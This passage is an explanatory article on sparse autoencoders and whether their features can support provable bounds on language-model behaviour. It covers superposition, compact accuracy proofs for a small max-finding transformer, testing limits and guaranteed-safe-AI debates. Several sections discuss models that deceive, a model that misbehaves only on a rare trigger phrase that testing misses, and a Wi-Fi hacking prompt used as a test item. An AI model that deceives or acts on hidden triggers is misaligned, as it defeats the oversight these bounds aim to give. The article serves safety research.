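# Provable bounds on model behaviour from sparse autoencoder features

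## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of a provable bound

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few components, called features, from a long list. Each feature is a direction in the larger model's internal space that is active on few inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. A provable bound is a limit on some quantity, such as a model's error rate, that comes with a mathematical proof.

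People connect sparse autoencoders with provable bounds because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A proof could cover the rest, but proving anything about billions of unlabelled numbers looks hopeless unless somebody first finds structure in them. Features might be that structure. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method to language models, ends with the "ambitious dream" of a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of behaviours such as deception. That remains a long way off. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a bound from the features of a small story-writing model, but the bound is only somewhat informative within a single layer and uninformative for the model as a whole.

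### Inside a language model

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The numbers a model computes between input and output are its activations. Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

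A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head takes some of the residual stream at one token and adds a transformed copy at another, with a strength that depends on the tokens involved. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron multiplies the entries of the token's vector by its own weights, adds them up and applies a non-linear function. In the simplest designs this function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

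The ReLU is a major reason proofs are hard. Each neuron is either on or off, so a layer of 512 neurons has up to 2<sup>512</sup> on-off patterns, which is too many to check one at a time.

### Superposition

Most neurons stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a reader learns very little from knowing that it is on.

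The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more than two features in the same two dimensions.

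Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 has a component of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, as if the neighbour were weakly active. A ReLU with a suitable offset can filter out small components, and rarely active features are seldom active together, so the extra features are worth the interference when the set is sparse. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane.

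Interference makes it harder to establish general statements about a model. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study its counterpart in the connections between features. They have come to regard this counterpart as a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to reasoning about the model more broadly, as a bound requires.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features, so superposition is not the only cause of mixed neurons. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. They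 stopped trying to build readable models and instead decomposed ordinary ones after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries into a longer vector $z$ with $n$ entries, one for each feature, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

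$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. The full set of features is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

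The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, which is the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths of all active features, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so each active feature increases the loss. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use every feature at once, and since $n$ is larger than $d$, it could copy the vector perfectly and we would learn nothing from the features.

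The penalty also pushes every strength towards zero, including those of features that should be active, so the reconstruction comes out too small. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty from the loss and using a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the others to zero. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK for the same reason.

Neither version of the loss measures how readable the features are or how the model later uses the vector. Readable features are a by-product of training the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time.

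A small invented case shows the parts at work. Let the activation be $x = (3,\ 0.5,\ 2)$ and let the dictionary hold four directions:

- $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, active on French text
- $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$
- $d_3 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, active on questions
- $d_4 = (0.6, 0, -0.8)$

With all offsets at zero and an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder, the encoder computes the dot product of $x$ with each direction: 3, 0.5, 1.9 and 0.2. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3 and 1.9. The readable description is "a question in French", and the reconstruction is

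$$\hat{x} = 3\,d_1 + 1.9\,d_3 = (3,\ 1.14,\ 1.52)$$

The remaining error is $(0,\ -0.64,\ 0.48)$, which has length 0.8. The two features account for 95% of the activation's squared length, the measure researchers usually report, but the error is still 22% as long as the activation. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ would increase the error slightly, because the best strengths for the same two directions would shrink to 2.8 and 1.7.

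Suppose that a ReLU neuron in the next layer has the weights $(0, -0.8, 0.6)$. Its output is 0.8 on the true activation and exactly 0 on the reconstruction. The description "a question in French" therefore leaves out any effect this neuron has on the model's answer. Real errors need not align so closely with a neuron's weights, but nothing in the training of an SAE prevents it.

Two methods related to the SAE extend the idea beyond one vector at one place in the model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explores transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP layer, from input to output, with a wider, sparsely active layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduces crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers from one shared set of features.

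### From a toy model to GPT-4

In October 2023, about a year after the work on superposition, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation samples and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. To see how much the features captured, they replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. With the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most closely, the damage was 21% of what deleting the MLP layer would cause, so they counted 79% of the layer's contribution as recovered. A run with 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%. They left open whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

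*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Its three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The larger dictionaries had more unused features. In the largest, roughly 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

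A month later Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, with only 7% of them dead in this sense. They also showed that an SAE's score depends heavily on how it is measured. Their SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance when measured against the damage from setting the residual stream to zero, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. They preferred to measure the computation needed to train a model that performs as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, which was 10% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. This result is much less encouraging for anyone hoping to reason about GPT-4 through its features.

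All these figures are averages over sampled text. They are useful for comparing dictionaries, but they don't limit how large the error can be on a particular input or what effect it can have there.

### What a bound is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a bound on a model's performance in this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,f(l, \mathcal{M}(t))\,] \ge b$$

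Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a specific trained model, $t$ is an input from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $l$ is the correct label, and $f$ is a score. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the model's accuracy and $b$ is a lower bound on it. If $f$ instead marks bad outputs, reversing the inequality gives an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves, provided that $f$ can be defined exactly.

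The simplest way to prove a bound is to run the model on every input. Gross and colleagues could do this because their models only had to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, so there were only 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. For a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits. A proof that covers a language model's behaviour on all such texts therefore has to use the model's structure to avoid checking each one, which usually makes the bound looser.

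A bound can be valid but vacuous, meaning it is so loose that even a broken model would satisfy it. For example, every model has an accuracy of at least 0%. Gross and colleagues' models had an average true accuracy of 99.92%, yet some of the proof strategies that used less compute gave a lower bound of only about 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% expected from guessing at random among 64 answers.

The inequality above is also a claim about the average case. A model that fails on at most 0.1% of inputs may still fail a million times in a billion uses, and the bound does not identify which inputs cause those failures. It holds only for the input distribution in the theorem, and a user who searches for failures draws from a different one. A worst-case claim, that no input leads to a certain output, would still hold for such a user. But a single counterexample refutes it, so it is true of far fewer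 models, and it is generally harder to prove where it is true.

Proofs of average-case claims also use worst cases, which causes confusion. Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on average accuracy, but they assume that any part of the model they can't explain takes the most damaging values possible. In the example of the French question, that would mean replacing the error vector with the most damaging vector of length 0.8. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the result of such a proof as a worst-case bound on performance. This is accurate if "worst case" refers to the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out, but the bounded quantity is still an average over inputs. An SAE with a small error on typical text may therefore be of little help in a proof, because the proof has to account for every effect the error could have, including effects that didn't occur in the measured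 samples.

### Readable features, recovered features and bounded behaviour

Work on SAEs contains several kinds of claim that sound like guarantees. Suppose a dictionary includes a feature that seems to stand for lying.

One kind of claim is about what a feature means, such as that it is active on text about lies and not on other text. Templeton and colleagues tested such claims by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted the proposed meaning, and by turning features up or down to see whether Claude's behaviour changed to match. These tests provide evidence from samples rather than proof. They also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against concluding much from them, since a model can represent lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying.

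*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular SAE training method recovers all the underlying features when the data come from a specified statistical model. The theorem does not bound any language model's outputs, and only experiments can show whether a language model's activations fit that statistical model.

A provable bound on model behaviour is a statement about outputs, for example that a given model asserts something it represents as false on at most one in 10,000 prompts from a stated distribution. A well-labelled lying feature does not establish such a bound, because the model might produce a lie through a computation that depends on the reconstruction error, as with the neuron's 0.8 in the worked example. Even with perfect recovery of every feature, someone would still have to prove how the later layers turn those features into words.

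## Deciding what is to be guaranteed

A guarantee requires first stating the claim precisely enough that a proof or a counterexample could settle it. Most claims about a model $\mathcal{M}$ take one of four forms.

| Form | Statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a stated input distribution | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(x,\mathcal{M}(x))]\ge b$ | On questions drawn at random from a fixed bank, the model gets at least 90% right. |
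| Property of every input in a region | For all $x\in R$, $P(x,\mathcal{M}(x))$ holds | No change of up to 1% in each pixel makes the model misread this stop sign. |
| Probability of a rare bad output | $\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x)\text{ is bad}]\le\varepsilon$ | In reply to this prompt, the model names a banned product at most once in ten million times. |
| "The model never deceives" | For all $x$, $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is not deceptive | In no conversation does the model deceive its user. |

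The accuracy theorem that Gross and colleagues proved for a small transformer bounds an average score. The probability of a rare output is technically an average too, but it is so small that it needs separate treatment. A bound that is loose by one percentage point can still show that a model is at least 89% accurate, but it cannot show that a failure happens less than once in ten million times.

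A claim that an output is rare must also be specific about the source of randomness. Language models normally pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so one prompt can produce many replies. The claim may concern these random choices for a fixed prompt, prompts drawn at random from a distribution, or both.

The same proof strategy can support a claim about an average or about every input, as Jason Gross, lead author on the compact-proofs paper, explained in an interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. His proofs divide the inputs into cases, bound the worst result in each case and combine these bounds according to how often the cases occur. Someone who cares more about certain inputs, or wants to show that no bad input exists, can change how much each case counts and keep the strategy, but the resulting bound may be much worse.

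How firmly someone has established a claim is a separate matter from its form. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay in defence of formal proof in AI safety, distinguishes three types of proof:

- A boolean proof settles whether a statement is true, such as "subsystems A and B never operate at the same time".
- A proof of a sound bound gives a limit that certainly holds, such as "the chance that subsystem C exceeds 15°C is at most 1%".
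- A proof of convergence shows only that an estimate would approach a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough. The figure available today may be wrong.

A certificate computed from samples is different again. It gives a definite number, but there is a stated chance that the number is wrong.

### What testing can establish

Suppose that a model fails independently with probability $p$ on each trial. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

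$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, where the 3 is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$ rounded up. After 1,000 clean trials, the tester can therefore rule out failure rates above 0.3% at that confidence. Ruling out rates above one in ten million takes about 30 million clean trials, or nearly a year of testing at one trial per second. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47 million trials in total. Raising the confidence to 99.9% with no failures takes about 69 million.

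The calculation also assumes that the judge, human or machine, recognises every failure. If the judge misses half of them at random, the tester needs twice as many trials to support the same claim.

This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method from 1934. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit and so gives an upper limit of about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$. The paper also reports replies sampled from one model, for one prompt, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. There were no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a bound based on the test at 0.7 would not have covered use at 1.0.

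The same limit applies to prompts. A model might misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, which occurs in one in a trillion prompts from the test distribution. Thirty million random tests have about a 0.003% chance of including the phrase. The resulting bound, that fewer than one in ten million prompts cause a failure, would be true for that distribution, but a user who knows the phrase could make the model fail every time.

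### Two guarantees that do not use sparse autoencoders

Proving that a model is harmful at least some of the time can take far fewer samples. Nazeri and colleagues do this for one model, one prompt and one rule for what counts as harmful. The possible replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Suppose the model picks the first three tokens of a harmful reply with probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, so that this opening has a probability of 0.001. If the opening is already harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful too, so the model produces harmful replies at least 0.1% of the time. The search adds up the probabilities of the harmful openings it finds. It doesn't extend an opening once it is harmful, so it never counts a reply twice and the sum cannot exceed the true probability.

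To find harmful openings quickly, Nazeri and colleagues average the residual-stream vectors of 64 harmful replies and subtract the average for 64 harmless ones. The search then favours likely branches whose activations point in the resulting direction. This direction works much like a feature labelled "harmful", although the method uses no autoencoder. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less harm and the bound is weaker but still valid. People can therefore use an unproved idea about a model's internals to find a proof that does not depend on the idea being true.

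In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about three billion parameters, for software to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found nothing harmful, which left the probability of a harmful response anywhere between 0 and about 9%. With the same budget, the search proved a lower bound of about $4\times10^{-8}$ at its most successful setting. The highest lower bound in any of the four experiments was $1.3\times10^{-6}$, also for Llama 3.2 3B. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model tested with a different prompt, the bound never exceeded $3.1\times10^{-14}$ and was zero at the lowest temperature.

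A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply, but these are lower bounds. They can show that a model is not perfectly safe, and the harmful replies that the search finds may be useful for retraining. To get an upper bound from the tree, the search would have to show that harmless replies account for nearly all of the probability, and with ten options at each of 128 tokens, the tree has up to $10^{128}$ branches. The only upper bounds in the experiments came from ordinary sampling and ranged from about 4% to 28%.

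Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove claims about every input in a region, for image-processing networks. They study circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly carry out a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the activations of all the other components with fixed values, often zero, and checking on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit $f_C$ to agree with the full network $f_G$ throughout a continuous region $\mathcal{Z}$:

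$$\text{for all } z\in\mathcal{Z}:\quad \|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta$$

In their experiments, $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every image whose pixel values are all within a small distance of those in one of three test images. To prove the claim, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and an automatic verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. Starting from the full network, they test each component in turn and remove it only if the verifier certifies that the claim still holds.

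All the circuits found this way met the criterion, as the method ensures. When the verifier checked sampling-based circuits over the same regions, only 46.5% passed for a network that classifies small photographs, 27.6% for traffic signs, 19.2% for handwritten digits and 9.5% for a network that steers aircraft along taxiways. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 of the 72 filters in the photograph network, compared with 16 for the sampling-based ones. An explanation that fits every tested input can evidently fail on an input very close by. This is a reason for caution about SAE features too, since most of the evidence for them comes from samples.

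The certified circuits took far longer to find. For the photograph network, each took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling. The networks are also tiny. The one for handwritten digits has 10,479 parameters, so Llama 3.2 3B is roughly 300,000 times larger. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are limited for state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to apply more widely as verifiers improve.

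Their theorem is also narrower than it may sound. For the classifiers, they compare only the score of the correct class, so the other scores could differ enough for the circuit and the network to give different answers. Even if the two give the same answer, that answer may be wrong.

### The specification problem

Both groups could prove something because they defined the property by an exact rule. Hadad and colleagues used a numerical difference, and Nazeri and colleagues used word lists in three of their four experiments. In the Wi-Fi experiment, a reply counted as harmful if it named any of three programs, one of which was Scapy, a general-purpose networking library. One reply that met this rule warned that hacking without consent is illegal and then listed Scapy for "network-related tasks". The proved bound is correct for the word list, but most people probably would not call this reply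 harmful.

Deception is even harder to specify, because a false statement can be an honest mistake or part of a story, and a true statement can mislead. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true, what the user is likely to conclude, and perhaps whether the model has something like an intention to mislead. Nobody has a formula for these in terms of tokens and weights.

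One way around the difficulty is to use another model's judgement. Filan told Gross that, for large models, it is "not obvious what predicate we want to prove". Gross thought this a much smaller problem than writing the proofs, and suggested starting with a weak stand-in for safety, such as "another large model looks at the output and says it is safe". Filan objected that an output can look good without being good. Gross replied that a sufficiently short proof would show which parts of the model make its outputs look safe, and people could then examine whether those parts also make them safe. This requires a very short proof about a large model, which Gross doesn't expect to get for deployed models unless developers first change them to make proofs easier.

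An SAE feature labelled "deception" is another possible stand-in. Its strength $z_{\text{dec}}(x)$ has an exact formula, so "$z_{\text{dec}}(x)\le\tau$ for every input $x$", where $\tau$ is some threshold, is a claim that someone could in principle prove. To conclude that the model never deceives, they would also need this:

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \text{the model deceives on } x \;\Rightarrow\; z_{\text{dec}}(x) > \tau$$

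The second claim is that the feature is active whenever the model deceives someone. Like the original claim, it doesn't define "deceives". If it is false for even one input, the theorem about the feature can be true while the model deceives someone. If the feature is also active when the model summarises a novel about a con artist, the theorem is false even for a model that never deceives anyone.

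The usual tests of labels start from passages on which a feature is active, so they provide little evidence about the cases it misses. To find those, researchers would have to start with examples of deception and check whether the feature is active on each. Even if it were active on all of 1,000 examples, the $3/n$ rule would only show, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 0.3% of examples like those. People would also still have to decide which examples count as deception.

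It may be better to choose a narrower property that has a definition. Gross gives the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". Proving this seemingly trivial property would also prove that attackers cannot run arbitrary code in the browser, because such code could print a document. He adds that proving only that unwanted printing is very rare would not give the same protection. It is unclear what the equivalent property would be for deception.

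### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of systems with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's output. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the output meets the specification according to the world model, possibly with a stated probability. If an AI system controlled a cooling plant, for example, the world model would describe how each valve setting affects the temperature, the specification would set a temperature limit, and the verifier would block any setting unless it could show that the temperature would stay within the limit.

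In this arrangement, the AI system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can check what it produces. Gross also prefers proofs about outputs in most high-stakes settings. He would have a general model write ordinary code and then prove things about the code, which is much simpler than the model. Filan is less sure this would always be possible, since aviation still relies on pilots and air traffic controllers even though nobody can prove things about them.

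The proposal does not remove the specification problem. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss why "harm" and "never lies" are hard to define formally. They rank specifications from 0 to 7, with level 4 covering those in which neural networks represent some of the concepts. A specification that uses a deception feature would fit there, but the feature's label would need the same justification as before.

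Critics have concentrated on the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, so any proof would apply to a simplified picture of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about its software but not about the landing itself or against a faulty transistor in the computer. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

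The essay in reply, which speaks only for its own writers and not for everyone behind the proposal, accepts that the guarantees concern a model of the world. It argues that this model does not have to be exact, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, and it may also allow for things that could not happen. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the temperature, and a proof that needs only this limit is safe to rely on. A monitor can also compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. The essay also points out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

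This is a good answer where engineers can measure and bound the relevant quantities, though even there the evidence is mixed. The essay's example of a useful simplified model is the simulation in which a Google DeepMind robot learned table tennis, and the essay acknowledges that this simulation has no certified error bound. A monitor also helps only if it detects the divergence early enough for the backup to work.

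Much less can be guaranteed about deception. It is easy to write a rule that blocks every deceptive reply, for example by allowing only a short list of approved sentences, but that rule would also block most useful replies. Proving that a less restrictive rule still blocks every deceptive reply would require a definition of deception.

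## Proving a bound for a small model understood by hand

The specification problem disappears when a task has one right answer for every input. Gross and colleagues chose such a task for the accuracy theorem described earlier. The model is given four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 small transformers on this task from different random starting points, worked out by hand how the models find the answer, and used this to write proofs far shorter than a check of all 16.8 million inputs. They didn't use a sparse autoencoder, but their experiment is still the clearest example of what an explanation must provide to support a proof, and an explanation based on features would have to provide the same.

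### How the models find the largest number

Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 dimensions, which comes to 8,320 weights. The four numbers are its tokens, and it gives its answer at the last position. Because the model is so simple, Gross and colleagues could multiply its weight matrices together and write everything it does as a few tables:

- The attention table (64 × 64) gives the score with which each possible last number attends to each other number.
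- The copying table (64 × 64) gives what an attended number adds to the score of each possible answer.
- The direct table (64 × 64) gives what the last number adds to the answer scores without going through attention.
- Two small tables hold the effects of position.

The rows of the attention table are nearly identical, so the last number hardly affects where the head attends. Within each row, the score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number attended to. The model then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1. A number therefore gets about $e^{1.24}\approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number one below it. In the copying table, each number adds most to its own score, on average about 22 points more than to any other answer. The other tables have little effect. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention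 scores to zero, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

On the input (12, 40, 7, 39), for example, 40 gets about 77% of the attention and 39 gets about 23%. The head gives the number it copies an average lead of 22 points, so 40 scores roughly 0.55 × 22, or 12, points higher than 39. Entries in the direct table have an average size of about 2.5, which is too small to change the answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

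In this simple explanation, the model attends to the largest number and copies it. The explanation rests on averages and on tables that are only approximately regular, so it does not yet prove anything about accuracy.

### An argument for any weights and a calculation for these

Each proof has two parts. The first is a procedure $C$ that takes a model's weights and returns a number, together with a mathematical argument that for every model $\mathcal{M}'$ with this architecture,

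$$C(\mathcal{M}') \le \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,f(l,\mathcal{M}'(t))\,]$$

The right side is the model's accuracy on four numbers drawn uniformly at random. The second part is the record of running $C$ on one trained model $\mathcal{M}$. If $C(\mathcal{M})$ is 0.95, the model is at least 95% accurate.

The argument holds for any weights, including those of a broken model, for which $C$ would return a low number. A mistaken explanation therefore cannot make the theorem false. The explanation only helps the researchers choose a procedure that needs little computation and is likely to return a high number. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, because the argument is short by comparison.

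The one remaining technical gap is that the argument assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Closing it would require a separate bound on the rounding error. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to provide this bound but leave it for future work.

The procedures handle the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out by pessimal ablation, which replaces them with the values that do the most damage. An ordinary circuit test uses zeros or typical values instead. If the model would still answer correctly with the worst values, it must also answer correctly with its real ones. Otherwise the proof counts the input as an error, even if the model gets it right. In the example above, 40 led by 12 points. The input would count as correct if the unexplained parts could shift the scores by at most 5 points, and as an error if they could shift them by 15.

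### From every input to pairs of numbers

Running the model on every input takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. Gross and colleagues wrote 101 other proof strategies, which all need fewer operations and give lower bounds on the accuracy.

The best of these considers only three numbers at a time. Take the input (40, 12, 7, 25) and some wrong answer. Let $a_t$ be the attention on number $t$ before scaling, and let $v_t$ be the amount by which copying $t$ favours 40 over the wrong answer. The head's contribution to the lead of 40 is the average of the $v_t$, weighted by the $a_t$. If $N$ is the sum of $a_t v_t$ for the numbers 40 and 25, and $D$ is the sum of their $a_t$, then this contribution is

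$$\frac{N + a_{12}v_{12} + a_{7}v_{7}}{D + a_{12} + a_{7}}$$

which always lies between

$$\frac{N + 2a_{12}v_{12}}{D + 2a_{12}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N + 2a_{7}v_{7}}{D + 2a_{7}}$$

These two fractions are the head's contributions on the inputs (40, 12, 12, 25) and (40, 7, 7, 25). The direct table adds the same amount for these inputs and the original because all three end in 25. So if the model answers 40 on both simpler inputs, it also answers 40 on the original.

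Position complicates this slightly, so the proof assumes the most damaging order of the numbers. It then checks only the largest number, the last number and one other, with a few cases for how often the third number appears. There are at most $64^3$, or about 262,000, such triples. This is called the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

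A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, would have more than 100 trillion triples, so Gross and colleagues also looked for sub-cubic proofs, which require checking only pairs. These proofs depend on attention rising steeply with the size of a number. In the model they studied most closely, copying the largest number usually gives it a lead of at least 7 points over every wrong answer. A smaller number typically favours some wrong answer by up to 43 points before weighting by attention. A number one below the largest gets about a third as much attention, so it could contribute roughly 13 points, enough to change the answer, but a number three below could contribute only about 1.1 points.

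The proof therefore takes the most harmful values found among all the distant numbers and shows that the answer is still right, so it doesn't have to check those numbers one by one. It counts an input as an error if a second number is too close to the largest, usually within a few steps. The proof takes about $2^{21}$ operations, and the bound falls to 70.2%.

Half of that bound depends on what Gross and colleagues call the mean+diff trick. Suppose a score is the sum of $f(x,y)$ and $g(y,z)$, and a proof needs the lowest possible total but can only afford to look at two variables at a time. Let $f$ be 10 when $y$ is 0 and −10 when $y$ is 1, and let $g$ be the reverse. The true total is always 0. Minimising the two parts separately gives −20, because it uses $y=1$ in one part and $y=0$ in the other. The trick is to move the average of $g$ for each $y$ into the first part before minimising:

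$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)] + \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)]$$

This gives the correct answer of 0. It works well when $g$ barely depends on $z$, and the researchers can use their understanding of the model to identify which quantities vary so little. Without the trick, the bound is only 34.9%.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
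|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% (exact) | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, attention matrices never multiplied out | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much of the model a proof treats as a black box. It is the number of values that someone would still have to look up if the explanation were exactly right. Brute force explains nothing, so it needs 64 answer scores for each of the $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof needs only the 12,800 entries of the three large tables and two small ones, or roughly $2^{14}$ values.

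Most of the reduction in proof length thus comes from the first and simplest insight, that the model is a sum of separate parts and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Further understanding shortens the proof much less and loses a lot of accuracy. At this model size, the proofs with a simplified attention table take at least as much computation as the basic sub-cubic proof, but part of that computation grows more slowly for larger models.

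Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They had observed that the copying table works but didn't know how the smaller matrices behind it produce that result, so they had to multiply the matrices out in full.

They also found that a given proof strategy tends to give a higher bound for models that fit the explanation better. But when different strategies are compared, the bound is lower for proofs that use more understanding, because people use the extra understanding to leave out more of the calculation, and even a good simplification lowers the bound somewhat.

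### Small errors that compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Two of them represent the numbers as vectors, and the other two, $Q$ and $K$, turn these vectors into attention scores. Multiplying the matrices takes a lot of computation in a large model, so a shorter proof would describe each one by a few simple patterns and bound the effect of the remainder.

What matters is how much the product of the four remainders can change one attention score relative to another in the same row. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the largest such change is 1.85. In the same units, the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so the real error is fairly harmless. But they could only find this figure by multiplying the matrices. They tried several cheaper ways to bound it:

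| Method | Bound on the change |
|---|---|
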